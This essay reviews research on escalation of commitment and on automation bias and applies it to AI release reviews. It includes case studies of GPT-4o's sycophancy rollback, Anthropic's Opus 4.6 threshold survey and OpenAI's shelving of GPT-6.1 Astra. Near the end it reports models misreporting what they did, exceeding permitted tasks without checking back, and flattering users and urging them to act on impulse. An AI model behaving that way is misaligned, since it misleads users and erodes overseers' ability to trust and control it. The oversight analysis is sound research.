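Other researchers studied products still in development. Companies often divide this work into stages and review the project before each one, much as OpenAI now does with its models. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, had 285 business people from executive MBA programmes review a failing, fictional project three times. All of them received the same performance figures, but they were generally more willing to continue if they had started the project themselves or if the product was highly innovative. Their willingness fell from one review to the next, but responsibility and innovativeness affected it as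 much at the last review as at the first.

Schmidt had also expected people to respond more to bad news from a credible source, but they did not. If executives at AI companies behave the same way, a warning from a respected outside assessor may not be enough to make them act.

Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, proposed that excitement about a really new product makes managers reluctant to stop its development. They compared an innovative product with an incremental one and, according to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, found that managers become highly committed to innovative projects. A company's most capable new AI model seems much closer to the innovative product.

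### Defending a decision or keeping a belief

Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed their experiment to separate a person's involvement in the first decision from their belief in the product. The 142 participants read about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for controlling truck emissions. In the high-involvement group, participants made the launch decision themselves. They learned that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched the valve became its brand manager. In the low-involvement group, a boss made the decision. In the scenario, these participants gave anonymous opinions of the valve's prospects, spent the next two years on another project, and then returned to help with the review.

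At the review, participants learned that the valve's market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The market had grown faster than expected and the sales force was happy, but an analyst had told participants at the start that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success and market growth for only 8%. The analyst's new forecast also valued the product at much less than the company was certain to get by selling the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose early forecasts implied that they would have. Of the remaining 130 participants, 68 chose to continue the project.

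Highly involved participants continued the project more often, but the two groups did not differ measurably in how they revised their beliefs. In both groups, people who had started with a better opinion of the valve judged its market share and market growth more favourably than the figures and their own earlier expectations justified. Participants also gave a factor less weight if the news about it was bad and more if it was good, although nothing in the case had changed what the valve's success depended on. Someone reviewing an AI system would do the same if she called a containment test decisive before launch and then described it as one indicator among many after the system failed it.

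The researchers concluded that biased belief drives escalation and that involvement is not necessary for it. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger. High involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before they adjusted for participants' revised beliefs, and by about 2.2 afterwards. The second figure was no longer statistically significant, mainly because it was less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to about 6, so involvement could still have had a large effect of its own.

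Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, point out another weakness in the design, which does not show whether participants' biased beliefs led them to continue or whether they decided to continue and then adjusted their beliefs to match. In their own experiments, participants who were responsible for a failing investment did not look for more favourable information than other participants did, but they evaluated the information they found in a biased way, and this partly explained why they invested more.

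Responsibility therefore distorted people's evaluation of evidence in one set of experiments but not in the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a way to reconcile these results. People who chose an option usually prefer it, whereas those who inherit someone else's choice include both supporters and opponents. In two experiments, newcomers who preferred the chosen option invested about as much in it as the people who had chosen it, and responsibility had no effect beyond that preference. This fits the valve experiment well, because it excluded anyone in either group whose first opinion was not favourable.

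### Preset rules and new decision-makers

If people continue a project because they believe in it, replacing the decision-maker helps only when the replacement neither shares that belief nor adopts it from colleagues. A replacement who favoured the launch from the start will probably continue as readily as the person who approved it.

Boulding and colleagues tested five remedies on executives. Better information did not help much, which makes sense if the problem is how people evaluate information. Having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule they chose themselves did not help much either, and some later ignored the rule. The two most effective remedies were committing executives at launch to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision-maker for the second decision. The new decision-maker was slightly more effective, but neither remedy reduced persistence to the level of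 the control condition.

A threshold in a company's safety framework is a predetermined rule for a reviewer who cannot change it. For executives who can rewrite the framework, it is closer to a rule they set for themselves, the kind that did little in the experiment. A rule that an outside body sets, or that the company cannot change during a review, would be closer to the remedy that worked.

Studies of real organisations also give some support to changing the decision-maker. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending by McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested giving responsibility for initial and later decisions to different people in a working organisation, and found conditional support for it.

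Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, found one reason a newcomer may not help. In one experiment, they told students about a previous participant whose investment in a company division had done badly, then put the students in charge of the next investment. Students who had imagined that person's thoughts and feelings gave the failing division more money than students who had tried to be objective. A second experiment produced a similar result with a manager's poor choice of employee. In a third, economics students invested more in a stranger's failing choice after writing about working with others than after writing about working alone. Each experiment had between 33 and 55 students, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. Still, a new reviewer from the same company will often know the person who approved the system and sympathise with their reasons.

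A newcomer who knows nothing about the project would have the opposite problem. The test results that justified the original release are still evidence, and a reviewer who ignores them will overreact to the latest warning. One solution would be to show the new reviewer all the original results but withhold the original verdict until she has written down her own. None of these researchers tested this. Anthropic's outside reviewers currently receive the company's conclusion along with the evidence.

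There is less support for simply holding decision-makers accountable. An influential 1992 paper by Simonson and Staw compared remedies, including accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to replicate the paper's accountability findings as a failure. The 2021 researchers ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability because their first had not reproduced the original effects.

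### How far product cases apply to AI companies

Participants in these experiments had no money or reputation at stake, and people may behave differently when they do. Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which past spending made people more likely to continue in hypothetical scenarios, but made the same people less likely to continue in a task that measured their actual behaviour. A percentage from the valve case therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an AI company will continue when it should stop.

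Real projects also create pressures that a short exercise leaves out. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) found that escalation in information technology projects was best explained by a "completion effect", in which finishing the project replaces earning a return as the goal. A team that has worked on a training run for months could easily make this shift, whereas someone who has spent an hour reading a business case has little to complete. Decisions in AI companies also usually involve several people, while most of these experiments tested individuals.

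The most important difference may be the kind of bad news. In the valve case, an analyst had already calculated, in dollars, what the company would gain by continuing and by stopping. AI reviewers have to estimate the chance of a harm that may never have happened before and that would fall largely on people outside the company. If they continue after a worrying test result, it is much harder to show that they were wrong. They can also find a respectable reason for continuing more easily, because the evidence seldom rules one out.

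## Experiments in which people check an AI system's answers

Unlike the experiments on capital punishment and failing products, some experiments ask people to judge an AI system. Researchers give them the system's answer to a hard question and ask whether it is right, which is the closest researchers have come to testing a release review. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can count both the wrong answers people accept and the right ones they reject. This work is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

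In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to decide whether to believe a model they knew was usually right. They ran two experiments and reanalysed an older one. In both new experiments, people did no better than they would have by copying the model's answer every time. A shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), treats the first experiment as preliminary.

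### A promising result from 2022

Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people talk with a language model while they answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and others came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. The participants answered more accurately than both the model alone and people without a model. Bowman and colleagues suggested that they did well partly because they cross-examined the model.

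Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts and found little sign of this on the factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. When Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues suspect that on the factual questions, many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

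A person using a model could score higher than either would alone, even if she never examines the model's arguments. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20, including 8 that the model gets wrong. If she answers those 20 herself and copies the model on the rest, she scores 78. With a better model that gets 95 right, she might know the answer to only one of the five questions it missed. She would then add one point, and she would be no better at spotting the other four mistakes.

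Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the reanalysis cannot establish that questioning the model did any harm. But it does show that the 2022 result is poor evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes on subjects they know nothing about.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, received four questions, each with two possible answers, and could consult gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

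Participants first stated how probable they thought each answer was. Half of them then read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. This step was much like the "consider the opposite" instruction that Lord, Lepper and Preston tested. Everyone then questioned the model however they liked, without using the internet, and stated their probabilities again. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

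Participants got 55% of the questions right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by adopting its original answers.

| After the conversation | Saw no arguments | Saw arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 69% | 73% |
| Typical increase in the odds given to the model's answer | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.38 |

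The middle row converts the reported changes in log-odds into ordinary odds. Someone who has no idea which answer is right should move from even odds to 3 to 1 after learning the answer of a model that is right three times in four. People who saw both arguments moved by about that much on average, while the others moved considerably further.

The arguments did not clearly improve people's judgement overall. The researchers published their main hypotheses and tests in advance, and those tests showed no benefit in accuracy, so the gap between 69% and 73% may be due to chance. The Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers, was better for people who had seen no arguments. Recchia and colleagues explain that this group trusted the model more firmly, which improved their score because the model was usually right. The same trust in a less reliable model would have made their score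 worse.

People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model had first got wrong. This would be the most useful finding for a safety review, which is meant to catch such errors. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. The remaining 12 included slips, one case of cheating and some apparent luck. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

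### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and let them check the model's claims elsewhere. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks they answered 48 questions from similar fields, for $17.50 each. The model this time was gpt-4-0613, which answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

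For each question, participants stated a probability, read the model's answer with its reasoning, and stated a second probability. They then searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and stated a third. Half of the participants also received research guidelines from the same model, which listed things to look up to check its answer. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The guidelines listed looking up the two verbs that differed as a high priority.

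People with the guidelines answered 73% of questions correctly and people without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The guidelines were part of the problem. Specialists reviewed those for the 12 questions the model had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those the model had labelled high priority. Release reviewers who ask a model how to test it could have the same problem.

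The researchers recruited the participants in two waves. In the first, people with guidelines did slightly worse than people without them (72% against 74%). In the second, which had different instructions and a bonus of $15 for a correct answer, the gap disappeared. These comparisons were exploratory too, and the second wave had only 39 people, so it is hard to say whether the bonus closed the gap.

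Recchia and colleagues asked for three probabilities, which let them separate two effects. The change from the first to the second shows how much people deferred to the model when they read its answer. The change from the second to the third shows how they handled what they found for themselves, which confirmation bias could affect. When the model was wrong, people were more confident in its answer after their research than before it. This happened in both groups and persisted in the wave with the bonus. Over the whole task, their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so they were somewhat sensitive to its mistakes.

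Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." How much finding nothing should raise a person's confidence depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose a non-expert would object to 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. She would find nothing wrong with 80% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1. If she started out 75% sure that the model was right, finding nothing should raise her confidence only to 77%. An expert who would object to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones could go from 75% to 96%.

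A report that testers found no dangerous behaviour is of little use to release reviewers unless they also know how often those testers find dangerous behaviour when it is present.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. They think people may have become surer of the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. That is plausible, but even an unbiased person might become more confident, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements and a non-expert who checks them will mostly find that they are correct. The analysis of confidence in the model's answers was also exploratory. Researchers could test for bias more directly by giving the same search results to people who had seen different answers from the model, much as Lord, Ross and Lepper gave the same studies to both sides.

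The closest thing to such a comparison is a group of ten people who answered the questions by searching the internet without seeing the model's answers. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Their searches therefore found useful information, and people who had both that information and the model's answer should have been able to do better than either alone, provided they could tell when their own findings were solid. People who had both did not do better, which suggests that the model's answer partly replaced their own research instead of adding to it. This is weak evidence, because the ten people were not randomly assigned and their scores varied widely. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 58% and 50%.

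### When objecting takes more work

The design of a review form can also affect how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

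Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more errors than the other half but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The paper's abstract mentions only the extra missed errors, which makes the requirement sound worse than it was.

If missing a danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm, a release review would be worse off even if it avoided one false alarm for every extra danger it missed. Many review forms probably discourage objections by letting a reviewer pass a test with a tick but requiring a paragraph to fail it. A company could avoid this by requiring the same amount of explanation for either verdict.

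People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more of the correct figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in a survey that 1,230 of the participants completed. They could not randomly assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. But if the attitudes are responsible, AI companies have reason to worry, because their staff are unlikely to be sceptical of AI.

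A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. In Russo's experiments, by contrast, an option's early lead affected how people interpreted later information. The results may differ because Russo's participants were working towards a single decision, whereas these participants could judge each table separately. A release review is more like Russo's task, because every test result contributes to the same verdict.

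Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In a safety review, the most important errors in an AI-written summary may well be of this last kind, where every number is accurate but the test does not measure what the summary claims.

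### Doctors given faulty advice

Participants in these experiments were mostly amateurs, and a company would hope its reviewers do better. Research on whether professionals do better has mainly been on doctors, whose expertise helps but who still accept a lot of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

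Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

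Both experiments compare doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice, so the difference in their results combines the harm of being misled with the loss of the help that good advice provided. Measuring the harm alone requires knowing how the same doctors would have done with no advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts did better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they changed a right answer to a wrong one because of it. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6% and 11%. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. This is not necessarily a mistake, since two equally good and independent estimates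 deserve equal weight.

A 7% error rate alone is not enough to decide whether reviewers should use AI tools, because the same tools also corrected mistakes. Time pressure did not make the experts change right answers to wrong ones more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted judgement is not a good sign that she has checked it.

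People may be misled just as easily by advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. If that holds generally, reviewers may still accept errors in a summary when a colleague writes it instead of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

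*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. To reduce automation bias, the trial also showed half of the physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

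The trial cannot show which part of the warning helped. It may also overstate how well other models can catch errors, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Models trained on similar data may share some natural mistakes, and would then give those mistakes a green light.

### From single answers to a whole system

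Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, which are far weaker than those companies now release. A newer model would get more of their questions right and probably contradict itself less, so people would have fewer mistakes to find and fewer clues to help them. Checking its answers could then lower accuracy and still be worthwhile. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, and a reviewer catches half of the 20 mistakes but also wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers, which is 49 of them. She ends with 941 correct verdicts, compared with 980 if she had accepted everything. But if accepting a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, her review prevents 190 units of harm and causes 49.

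The experiments were also easier than a release review because participants knew that the model was usually right, and the researchers knew exactly how often. Nobody knows what proportion of systems like the one under review have turned out to be safe, and not every question in a safety review has an answer that a specialist can look up afterwards.

A reviewer could judge every answer correctly and still not know whether the system was safe. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, 300 randomly chosen tests have a 97% chance of missing it. Companies therefore search for dangerous behaviour deliberately instead of sampling at random, and reviewers must judge how good that search was, which none of these experiments tested.

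In other ways, release reviewers are better placed than the participants. They usually know the subject, work in teams and can spend days on a question. Recchia and colleagues say the strong bias they observed may not carry over to expert judges or better oversight methods. But they did not use models trained to persuade people, and a persuasive model could make checking harder.

They also raise a concern, which they call implicit consultancy, that applies to whole systems. A reviewer deciding whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, can guess that the model would claim to be. Because the model is right about so much else, she may be inclined to believe the claim before she looks at any evidence. The experiments did not test this, but researchers could do so by telling only some reviewers what a model says about its own safety.

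The results apply most directly to reviewers who use AI systems to sort test transcripts, because deciding whether an AI was right to mark a transcript as harmless is much like the tasks in the experiments. A company could measure its reviewers' automation bias by hiding some transcripts with known violations among those the AI has marked harmless, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would also have to count how many harmless transcripts the reviewers wrongly flag.

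## What the records of actual AI release decisions show

AI companies seldom publish how they reached a particular release decision, but three recent decisions are documented well enough to examine. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of a junior AI researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Each time, the reviewers had both reassuring and worrying evidence. The companies' accounts and outside critics reveal a fair amount about that evidence, but it is much harder to find out why the reviewers weighed it as they did. Commercial pressure, a missing test or honest disagreement can lead to the same decision as bias, and there are no known correct answers to check the decisions against, as there were in the experiments.

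### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

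A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the company's review. Staff had run automated tests of the model's skills and personality, along with safety tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. They had also run an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

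The objections came from expert testers, who are experienced model designers that talk to each new model before launch. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its launch process did not include a test for it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the hands-on checks.

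The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses to judge A/B tests. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, whether it does so by helping people or flattering them.

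An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% sure that an update is good rather than flattering. Good updates do well in the A/B test 80% of the time, and flattering ones 90%. Testers feel uneasy about 20% of good updates and 60% of flattering ones. The table shows the reviewer's confidence after a good A/B result and then after the testers' unease, depending on how she interprets them.

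| How the reviewer interprets the evidence | Confidence after the A/B test | Confidence after the testers' unease |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both their correct weight | 89% | 73% |
| Thinks a good A/B result is four times as likely from a good update | 97% | 92% |
| Weighs the A/B test correctly but ignores the testers | 89% | 89% |

If a bad launch does three times as much harm as a needless delay, the company should hold the update back when the chance of trouble exceeds 25%. Only the reviewer who weighs both pieces of evidence correctly would hold it back, and even for her the decision is close. The reviewer who overrates the A/B test gives the testers' concerns their full weight and still launches. OpenAI's decision to launch therefore does not show that it dismissed those concerns, because it may have overrated the A/B test instead.

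Biased assimilation could explain that misunderstanding. OpenAI described the testers' warnings as "subjective flags", but nobody seems to have asked before the launch whether a flattering model would have pleased the A/B users just as much. Mahoney's referees made a similar mistake when they overlooked impossible group sizes in a paper whose results they liked. But the lack of a sycophancy test explains at least as much. If a test had measured the rise in sycophancy, reviewers could have weighed that number against the other results instead of relying on testers' feelings.

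Commercial pressure is hard to separate from the evidence in this case because the main argument for launching was that customers liked the product. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That explanation fits a commercial mistake and a biased judgment equally well. The decision may also reflect reasonable disagreement, since the testers who complained about tone had not predicted that the model would encourage people's anger.

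OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

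### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, though it later retired the model. This time the decision was whether to continue a model, but OpenAI again had to decide how much weight to give users' liking for it.

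Some of the people who protested had probably lost a tool that worked well for them. Others may have relied on the model emotionally, and OpenAI had described emotional reliance as a safety concern in May. Both groups would complain when the model disappeared, so the number of complaints could not show whether it was doing more good than harm. Suddenly withdrawing a model that people relied on also caused harm, which was a legitimate reason to bring it back.

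Bringing the model back was also in OpenAI's commercial interest, since unhappy customers can leave. Escalation of commitment is a less convincing explanation, because the company had already abandoned the model and brought it back only when customers objected.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model describes how the company decided that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. One team evaluated the model and wrote a report, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

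Anthropic had built a set of automated research tasks to rule this ability out. A model that does badly on them clearly cannot replace a researcher, but doing well doesn't establish that it can. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which the tasks can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic had therefore lost the evidence it had planned to rely on, although the scores didn't mean that the model had crossed the threshold.

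On a task to speed up computer code, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A scaffold is software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed-up at 427 times. Anthropic associated a speed-up of 300 times with about 40 hours of expert work.

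Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, not one of them thought that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a full substitute for a junior researcher. The company acknowledged this judgement was difficult and subjective.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey more closely. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had access to the questions and to summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than "unlikely within 3 months", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR concluded that the correct summary was that 15 employees put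 the chance below 50% after follow-up and one of the five never directly answered the question.

Anthropic followed up worrying answers more closely than reassuring ones. It contacted the five people whose answers suggested danger but not the other eleven, some of whom could also have misunderstood the question.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four of 16 employees think a model will probably cross a threshold and 12 think it won't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then shows six worrying answers, three of them mistaken, and 10 reassuring ones, one of them mistaken. If the company questions only the six employees who gave worrying answers, it corrects three mistakes and ends with three worrying answers. Questioning everyone would also correct the mistaken reassuring answer, leaving four worrying answers.

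In this example, the follow-up makes the result more accurate, since three is closer than six to the true figure of four. But all the remaining error makes the result too reassuring. If the company must decide whether anyone has a serious concern, it might miss the only person who does. To avoid this, it could question everyone, or a random selection from each group.

METR considered the selective follow-up a minor problem. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It considered the answer options a more significant problem. Someone who thought there was a 49% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have had to choose the most reassuring answer. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, the survey would have looked unanimous, even though a 30% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding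 an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

The survey form is also a rare record of what someone at Anthropic expected before employees answered. Its most important question was in a table about the capabilities a junior researcher would have "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

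METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The system card gives some evidence on this in its estimates of how much the model raised productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, or a doubling (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*). Such estimates may be far off, since METR's own trials had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

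### Bias and its rivals in the Opus decision

The selective follow-up and the wording of the form are the clearest signs of biased assimilation in any of the three cases. They suggest that Anthropic expected the model to fall short and checked the answers that contradicted this. But checking surprising answers first can be sensible, and the five employees may have misunderstood the question. It is also unclear how much weight the two executives gave the survey, or whether they knew about its weaknesses.

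The missing tests matter more, because Anthropic would hardly have relied on 16 opinions if its automated tasks could still have settled the question. The threshold also left room for reasonable disagreement, and if several employees had a different one in mind, it was not defined clearly enough for this purpose.

Anthropic was in a hurry. It disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations "under time pressure", and warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they do not fully understand. But its commercial motive for this finding was probably weaker than it looks. A model above the threshold needed a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Anthropic had prepared a report of this kind anyway because it was unsure about the threshold, and it published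 the report a few days after the launch.

Anthropic also changed one of its warning levels for biological weapons. In earlier versions of a trial in which experts wrote plans for making a virus, it treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting specialists, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Experts who used Opus 4.6 made 6.6 errors on average, which is above both levels, so the change did not affect this decision. But a company that can revise a warning level between models could do so when the change would affect the decision.

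METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report established this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had that evidence. METR was persuaded partly by its own test results and partly because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from those months of use when it released the model.

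One limit of METR's review was that Anthropic could veto its publication, although Anthropic neither did so nor removed anything. METR expected Anthropic to correct its own summary of the survey in response. Soon after the release, the blogger thezvi similarly separated the decision from the procedure in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought releasing the model was correct, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

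### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

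The reviewers had to weigh this against improvements in the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in areas such as "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The improvement and the failures may be connected, since a model that doesn't give up easily may also be more inclined to use tools without permission. Jain told reporters that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The published reports do not mention anyone at OpenAI who argued for releasing it.

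Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI already had tests for the problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. OpenAI had also claimed in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope. Reviewers could therefore compare GPT-6.1 with a recent result instead of relying on an impression. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to let deception block a launch.

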